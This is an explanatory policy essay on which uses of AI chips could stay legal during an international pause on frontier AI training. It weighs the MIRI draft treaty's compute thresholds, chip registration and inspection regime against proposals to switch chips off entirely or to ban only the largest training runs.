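# What AI chips could still be used for during a pause on AI training

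## What a training pause is and what AI chips do

A training pause is an arrangement under which AI developers stop training new models above a set size, either for a fixed period or until certain conditions hold. Advocates mostly want it to cover the most capable systems of the day, known as frontier models. They want governments to enforce it because a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind. No such agreement exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but acknowledged that the political will to adopt it was missing.

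Training is any computation that changes a model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. Chatbots use inference to produce every answer, and a pause on training does not by itself forbid inference.

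Negotiators need a unit for limiting the size of training runs, and the usual choice is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at top speed would need about 16,000 years to do that much work. A hundred thousand H100s would need 58 days at top speed, or just under four months at half speed, which is more realistic. The draft treaty's limit is far lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand H100s at half speed would reach it in a little over three weeks.

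### Why the proposals centre on chips

Besides chips, a training run needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy software in seconds, and ideas cannot be counted at a border, but AI chips are physical objects that can be. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use. The best-known families are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an H100 cost about $34,000 at release and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, before the buildings and the network. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and according to Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. The same 100,000 chips therefore need roughly 200 megawatts,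 which an electricity company would probably notice.

The supply chain is also very narrow. One firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of their fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues from this that inspectors should track the chips and not rely on finding secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and as distributed training methods improve, many modest sites could carry out one large run together.

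Chips are only partly traceable, though. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Huawei also makes its own chips through a separate manufacturing chain. A verifier could probably keep good track of chips that have yet to leave the factory, but would have to find the millions that companies have already bought.

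### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a language model with 30 billion parameters on 1,000 H100s. Its training text comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For one step the software takes a batch of, say, four million tokens and deals about 4,000 to each chip. (A model of this size does not fit on one chip during training, so engineers also split the model itself across several. The logic is the same.)

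A training step starts with the forward pass. Each chip multiplies the numbers that represent its tokens by the parameters of the model's first layer, feeds the result into the second layer, and so on through the last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. The chips then compare those probabilities with the actual next tokens to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition.

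Next, in the backward pass, the chip goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. These 30 billion numbers form the gradient. Computing it takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which the chip has to keep in memory until then.

Each chip now has a gradient based only on its own 4,000 tokens, so the chips exchange gradients over the network and average them. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 60 gigabytes, and the chips exchange data on that scale at every step.

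Last, the optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into a change) moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first chip, N is the number of chips, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each step goes. Common optimizers also keep two running averages for every parameter, which is one reason training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

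The whole step takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the 1,000 chips finish in roughly a second and a half at half speed. They then start on the next batch, and pre-training repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

### One inference request

When a user sends a finished model a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip first puts all of them through the layers in a single forward pass. It caches some of the intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token goes back in as input for another forward pass, so a long answer takes hundreds of passes. The chip doesn't calculate a loss or a gradient, and the parameters don't change.

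The two phases load the chip very differently. To generate one token, the chip must fetch all 30 billion parameters from its memory, which is 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the fetching takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. A chip that served one user at a time would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, so operators batch requests to let each fetch serve many users. Batching slows the output each user receives. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, and includes limits from network bandwidth and delays as well as from memory and arithmetic.

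### The same chips do both

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both include the forward pass. An operator can switch a chip from one to the other by loading different software. The large developers use their fleets for both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, whereas in 2024 research and training took the larger share. Besides language models, Google and Meta run recommender systems, which choose what appears in a user's feed, on a good share of their AI chips.

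An inspector who counts the chips in a building therefore learns what the building could do, but very little about what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart treat these as separate problems. Inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Checking what the chips compute is harder, and most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart review would need years of research first. Inspectors could look for signs of training, which involves a backward pass, more memory and heavy gradient traffic, whereas an answer to a user leaves the building as a few bytes per token. But an operator who wanted to cheat would have reason to disguise those differences.

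### How many chips there are

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts add up their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI converts a chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratios are usually similar at 16-bit precision. Real performance can differ from these peak-speed ratios, especially for inference, which depends heavily on memory.

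Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of those were running, since new chips take time to install. The same estimates imply that about 12 million had been sold by mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 31 million by mid-2026 and around 50 million by the end of that year.

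These figures are rough, since most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher total for the summer, 44 million H100-equivalents. It reports that about sixty very large sites hold 12 million, or 27% of the world's deployed capacity. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the percentage may not compare like with like. A fair range for late 2026 is 30 to 50 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

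A prohibited training run would need only a small fraction of the world's AI chips. The 100,000 chips in the Grok 4 example are about 0.3% of the 31 million. Even if a verifier could vouch for 99.5% of them, the rest would be enough for a run of that size.

### Breakout and overhang

One worry about leaving so many chips in working order is breakout, an open or secret attempt to build a prohibited AI system before others can stop it. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. If the chips are already in place, with power and networking, an AI breakout takes little longer than the training run. For a run like Grok 4's, that is about four months with 100,000 H100s, or under two weeks with a million if the work could be split among them efficiently.

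Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Chips are the clearest example. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a two-year pause, developers would end it with nearly seven times the computing power they started with, and could put much of it into training at once. Better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause.

If a pause leaves AI chips in place, its rules must specify which uses stay legal. Many uses fall between answering a user's question and training a giant new model, and some of these are hard to classify. Inspectors also need a way to confirm that the chips are doing only permitted work, at sites whose owners may want to hide something. The permitted work also affects what happens when the pause ends or breaks down, because it keeps the hardware running and brings in money that could pay for a faster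 restart.

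## The case for keeping monitored chips in use

The most detailed plan for a pause that leaves chips running is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and that finding out could take decades. Banning all use of AI chips for that long would mean giving up a great deal, so they designed the treaty to stop dangerous training while allowing most other uses.

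The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical rules.

### What operators could still do

The draft sorts training runs by total FLOP and puts no limit on inference with existing models.

| Activity | Rule |
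|---|---|
| Running existing models | Legal |
| New training below 10²² FLOP | Legal, with no report or approval |
| New training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs an advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and methods from an approved list |
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Post-training, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Same reporting rule from 10²² FLOP, illegal above 10²³ |
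| Medical AI, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations | Technical body may grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Non-AI computing | Legal |

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is strict by the industry's standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much computation, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the threshold low to allow for better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

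The developer of the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could train it on about 55 billion tokens without telling anyone, or on about 5.5 trillion with approval. Training on only 55 billion tokens would leave a model of that size badly undertrained, so most of the useful language-model training that stays legal would need approval.

To get approval for a training run, a developer submits all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives supervised access to all the training data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model during training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Companies would presumably hate this, because Chinese officials would be reading American firms' code and vice versa.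 Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

Post-training has a separate, lower cap because many capable models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

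Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. Data centres could also continue non-AI work, though they would have to convince inspectors that it wasn't AI work.

### The 16-chip rule

Inspectors can only enforce these limits on chips they have access to, so each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a facility it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together.

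Owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long that many chips would need to reach the limits. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed, and they assume it achieves half of that in practice:

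16 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Both times double at 16-bit precision. A developer couldn't get around the limits by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, because each 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

The next table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes. The last column is the drafters' timetable for finding and registering clusters.

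| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | Never |

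Someone with 16 hidden chips would need two years to exceed the limit on new models, and the result would probably be worse than the models already available. They could exceed the limit on post-training in about ten weeks, so the rule is much weaker against people who want to alter an existing model than against people starting from scratch. A 100,000-chip data centre could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon, so occasional inspections would be useless there.

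The timetable also doesn't match the treaty text, whose 120-day deadline applies to every covered cluster. The timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are likely to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to get quite difficult below 100.

### How inspectors would check the chips

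Once the chips are in declared facilities, Article VII, on verification, covers what happens to them. Operators would have to accept continuous checks on site. The technical body would choose the methods, which could include:

- inspectors in the building
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- monitoring features on the chips themselves, possibly with a remote off switch
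- the operator's own declarations of what the chips are doing
- re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether it matches

The technical body could also restrict the hardware to make cheating harder. It could cap the chips' speed, or slow the links between them so that they can run AI models but not train them together. Limiting the chips' numerical precision would also help to separate AI from other work.

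Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, could have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the agreement if countries saw it as unfair. It would also limit inspectors' access to the sites where a government could most easily hide something.

The most important paragraph puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the chips. If the technical body judges that its methods can't give enough assurance that some hardware isn't being used for prohibited work, the operator must power that hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off.

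It's hard to say how many chips would be running in the first year under that rule. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research, and the estimate the drafters use puts robust monitoring features on chips two to five years away. Until then, the drafters expect chips to be either monitored continuously on site or kept off. The text also has a gap that, on a plain reading, would let either the United States or China block an order to switch off its own data centres, because each can veto the technical body's decisions.

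Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that only this one would gather chips into monitored facilities. They expect monitoring and the ability to cut power to be enough inside those facilities, because in the worst case someone can shut down a whole site from a single point. This is a decent argument that the declared chips would be safe, but a poor one that they would stay in use, since it relies on the option of turning them off. Koopmanschap and Barten also largely adopt the drafters' view of what is technically sufficient, so their assessment isn't an independent test.

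### Why the drafters want to keep the chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and shutting down the supply chain. A country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure to break out of the pause, which would give others plenty of time to notice and intervene. They decided against destroying the chips because they think inspectors can track them and verify their use, and they doubted that the extra warning time was worth losing everything the chips do. Under their proposal, the Executive Council could also limit yearly chip production to keep breakout times from shrinking further. They present their approach as a compromise between safety and political viability, and concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

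A treaty that takes away tools people use every day would meet far more resistance than one that freezes them at their current level. In *The Closing Window*, a restatement of the plan by one of its drafters, Barnett (2026) expects society to grow more dependent on AI, which would make any restraint politically harder. Letting existing models run reduces that difficulty. Barnett describes powering chips off as a last resort, whereas under the 2025 text it follows automatically if checks are inadequate.

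Keeping some training legal would also help inspectors enforce the research ban that accompanies the training limits. The technical body could use approved mid-sized runs to track how capable a model can be trained with a given amount of computation, and so notice if algorithms were improving despite the ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors also review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for novel methods. People breaking the research rules would be tempted to use those clusters because they hold so much of the world's computing power.

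The other big argument for keeping chips in use is that a treaty that switched off every chip would have much less to offer countries that haven't signed. Under the draft treaty, members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them. In a post about countries that stay outside, MIRI adds that members could get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and that the coalition could ban imports of AI services developed elsewhere.

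This incentive should work well on countries that depend on imported chips, which is most of them. It does much less for the United States and China, and the treaty can't work without them. About four-fifths of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is already in those two countries, and China has its own manufacturing chain. For them, permission to keep running chips only reduces the loss from signing. They would have to sign because they feared superintelligence itself, or feared that the other country would build it. The penalty for leaving may not deter any country either. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed.

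### The nuclear precedent

That treaty, the NPT, is also the model for the bargain. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they may use nuclear power. Under a system called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities to make sure the use is peaceful. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities and, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote, uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues see their draft as conceptually the same, with chips in place of nuclear material.

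Under nuclear safeguards, states accept foreign inspectors and permanent cameras in sensitive industrial plants. Safeguards could also be a model for handling Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, and the drafters would like to copy that arrangement.

The analogy between AI chips and nuclear fuel is weaker on the physical side. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically needs around 90%. Enriching it further takes centrifuges and time, and inspectors can weigh and sample the material. A chip can be switched to a prohibited use by changing only its software, which leaves it physically unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as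 much more dual-use than fissile material, or even DNA synthesis tools.

A trained model is also harder to recover than diverted uranium, which inspectors can take away, because it is a file that can be copied. Barnett estimates that the best openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. Nuclear inspectors can still help by discovering a diversion before the state has built a weapon, but AI inspectors would have to catch a training run before it finished, which in a large data centre could mean within hours.

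In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) lists some differences of his own. Governments own the nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. Everybody accepts that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but people still disagree about AI. AI also involves far more money. He compares the $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer, with NVIDIA's stock market value of $4 trillion at the time. Market size and stock market value measure different things, but the gap would be large on any measure. One difference works in the treaty's favour. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers along with everyone else.

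NPT safeguards are also mainly for states without nuclear weapons. Under the AI treaty, the heaviest inspections would fall on the two leading powers, so the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants, but couldn't enter the plants themselves. Scher and colleagues think watching a data centre from its perimeter would give some clues but not enough assurance.

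The AI treaty would also have to work better than the NPT has. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. The NPT still gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but the drafters believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could end humanity. By their standard, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would fail.

### What the case assumes

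The case for keeping monitored chips in use depends on existing models being safe to run. The draft relies on a judgement about the models of August 2025, and Barnett's restatement a year later still assumes that the models in use are not catastrophically dangerous. The case also depends on inspectors being able to tell inference from training at sites whose operators may have the resources of a state.

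Nearly all the chips also have to be in declared facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest point. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, they count 15.7 million as owned by an identified company, and think that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Barnett adds that governments that see a treaty coming might stockpile chips before it starts.

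Finally, the case depends on dangerous models continuing to need large training runs. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60. At the slow end, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. At the fast end, this would happen in less than 14 months. The ban on AI research is supposed to prevent this, but Scher calls checking that countries obey it one of the plan's big question marks.

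## The case for switching chips off and the case for banning only the largest runs

Some people would go further than the draft treaty and switch off the world's AI chips, or get rid of them altogether. Others would restrict less than the treaty does, banning only the very largest training runs and leaving the rest of AI alone.

### Switching the chips off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, set out an early version of the strict position in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article in *Time*. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, including their own and their militaries'. He also wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, to be lowered over the years as algorithms improved. The only exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and he was willing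 to drop it if it complicated the agreement.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), proposing to remove both the chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over unaccounted-for chips. This would be very expensive, but Krueger is more worried about what governments will do if they wait. If dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, he expects them to drift towards mass surveillance. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they might bomb data centres and start a war. Removing the hardware early would avoid both, though he accepts that the plan works less well with every year of delay, as chips and capable models spread.

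The main argument for this position is warning time, which depends heavily on whether the chips are switched off or removed. A mothballed data centre of 100,000 chips could still pass the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit within an afternoon of being turned back on. Restarting the site might take days or weeks, depending on how thoroughly inspectors had disconnected it, but that is a short delay. Powering chips off mostly helps by making a violation obvious. Removing the chips and the factories gives far more warning, because a cheater would first have to rebuild the supply chain.

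Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a temporary version. He wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button*. He thinks a year of emergency effort to prepare for advanced AI could be worth a century of ordinary work.

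A cut of that size would still leave a lot of hardware. If the world has 30 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would be 300,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in under six weeks at half speed. Buterin's plan would slow the whole field, but governments would still need rules about what the remaining chips could do.

### Why an idle chip is easier to check

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can check whether chips are unplugged by using power measurements, thermal imaging or cameras. Inspectors don't need to see anyone's code or know what a normal workload looks like. To check that a running chip is doing permitted work, they have to learn something about the computation, which the operator may want to keep secret for legitimate commercial reasons.

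Suppose an operator secretly uses 1,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000. They draw about 2 megawatts, including cooling. If the other chips are being used to answer users' questions and the site draws 200 megawatts, the secret run accounts for 1% of its power and would be easy to miss. But the operator has no innocent explanation for drawing 2 megawatts, enough to power a small neighbourhood, at a site that is supposed to be off.

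A general shutdown would also help in the search for hidden sites, because any AI data centre found running would be a violation, whatever it was computing. Switching off the declared chips would not directly stop hidden sites, but those sites would still need power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tank truck of fuel a day.

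*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology for each part of a halt. It grades verifiably shutting down a chip factory "high", meaning that there are no technological hurdles, and monitoring through on-chip features or software "low", meaning that there aren't even working prototypes.

Not all of Scher and Thiergart's grades support the strict position. They also gave a high grade to data-centre controls, but that category combines remote off switches and slower network links with inferring a chip's workload from outside measurements. They think such inference would be difficult against a state that was trying to cheat, so I don't take the grade as evidence that inspectors can already do it.

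"Until checks are proven" could mean a few years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules for data centres within that time if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes is to build special verification hardware and install it in data centres. Some chips would have to stay on for this, because nobody can test a monitoring system on idle chips.

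### What idling would cost

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last a few years. If they last four years, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which cost $3.4 billion, loses about $850 million of chip life each year it stands idle. For 30 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives roughly $250 billion a year. That's probably too high, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The loss would also be smaller if chip factories stopped, since the idle chips would not fall behind newer ones.

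The bigger loss is the work the chips would have done. Chatbots would go offline, and so would many of the recommender systems that run on the same hardware. Demand for chips is high. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says chip production is limiting the growth of computing power and warns that rising prices could shut out researchers and scientists.

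However, part of that demand comes from training, which a pause would stop anyway. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. If other developers use a similar share, a good portion of the chips would have much less to do under any pause. Governments could switch those off first and lose relatively little. It looks like they would lose considerably more from a full shutdown, and I'm surprised that a partial one doesn't get more attention.

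### How the drafters answer

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, the drafters' commentary on a version of the draft treaty, accepts part of the argument. It says that chip owners could probably get around remote monitoring by exploiting security flaws in current hardware, which is why the treaty relies on on-site checks. Both sides would keep an unverified chip off, but they disagree about whether on-site inspectors can verify it with the tools they have now.

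The drafters also note that removing the chips gives a longer warning only if algorithms don't improve. A cheater who has to build a chip industry first needs a decade to break out, but could skip that step if better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model on gaming computers.

Gathering chips in declared facilities also keeps the stricter options open. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, chips in these facilities are easier to monitor, to keep switched off, and to destroy if a country persistently breaks the treaty. That's a good reason to gather the chips first, whichever view is right. It's less convincing to someone who expects the agreement to collapse suddenly, because the country that breaks it would then have the chips in one place, with power and cooling.

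Barnett and colleagues describe a compromise in which governments stop producing new AI chips and may not need to govern existing ones. Rival states could easily check that factories weren't making cutting-edge chips, and as a last resort one country might be able to impose the halt alone. The plan relies on the world not yet having enough chips to build dangerous AI. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues expected AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. It has roughly tripled or quadrupled since then, from about 12 million H100-equivalents to between 30 and 50 million, so it's now harder to be confident that the world has too few chips to build dangerous AI.

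### Banning only the largest runs

Others think that most of these controls are unnecessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulating frontier training rather than pausing it, but it makes a clear case that everything below a high threshold could be left mostly alone. Developers would assess the risks before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and regulators might eventually have to approve these runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches.

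Only a few companies can afford runs above the threshold, and they do them once or twice a year, so rules on these runs would hardly affect universities, hospitals and start-ups. Belfield expects compliance to cost the companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. Governments could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on following the rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily stopping all training above a certain amount of computation. The paper doesn't settle on a threshold but mentions two that often appear in proposals: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster. The cluster threshold is the top speed of about 100,000 H100s. Running at half speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over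 two days.

Some of the limits would be built into the hardware, such as a cap on what a chip can compute or a licence it needs to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan also includes chip registries, production quotas and restrictions on deploying models, so it would restrict some activity below the threshold.

The best practical argument for a high threshold is that governments could enforce it. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, where the training runs become too small to catch. The draft treaty's 16-chip rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and the number of chips that need two years rises in proportion to the limit:

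| Limit on a training run | H100s that would need two years to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty) | 16 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 8,000 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. If the limit were the size of Grok 4's run, inspectors would mostly be looking for sites nearly that big. Under the draft treaty, they would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard. Distributed training weakens this argument for a higher limit, because an operator could spread one large run across many small sites. But running many secret sites is still harder than running one.

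A high threshold would leave far fewer places to check, but it wouldn't remove the verification problem, because a big data centre that legally runs existing models could also be training a new one. Belfield suggests usage reports and audits, including a method in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

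### The argument that nothing has gone wrong so far

Supporters of a looser limit can also point out that no catastrophe followed training runs of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ask why runs 500 times smaller should be banned.

The same reasoning gives a different limit on how many chips people should be able to own without inspection. At half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to match Grok 4's training run. If we allow for algorithms becoming ten times more efficient and still want an unmonitored cluster to need 50 years, the limit could be 64 chips, four times the number in the draft.

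The trouble is the assumption of a single tenfold improvement. Even the slowest of the estimates mentioned earlier has the necessary computation falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the tenfold improvement arrives in just over two years and progress continues afterwards. With today's algorithms, the 64 chips would need about 495 years. After t years of progress they would need 495 ÷ 3ᵗ, so the owner's best strategy is to wait for a while and then start:

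| Years spent waiting | Years of training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

So the 50 years become less than seven. The calculation ignores memory limits, which a real cluster of this size might run into. Progress isn't always this smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump like that could come with very little warning.

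Algorithmic progress also undermines the appeal to past experience. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was safe in 2025, which is some evidence that repeating it with the same methods would be safe. But after two more years of progress, a run of the same size would be equivalent to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the 2025 methods, nine times as large as the run we have experience with.

I think this reply is mostly right, but it depends on research continuing. The draft treaty would ban research that makes AI more capable in general. If the ban worked well, the looser limit would be much safer than the calculation implies. If it worked badly, the draft's own limits would also become less effective over time, though they would start from a safer level. The objection is hardest to answer for people who want a high threshold and no restrictions on research.

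They could lower the threshold over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly, with help from broad tests of ability. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the computation, the panel would reduce the threshold accordingly. This is sensible, but the panel could learn of a more efficient model only after somebody had trained it, and a developer who wanted to keep the threshold high could hide the improvement. If the computation needed to match a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a limit that started at the level of Grok 4 would have to fall to the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six years.

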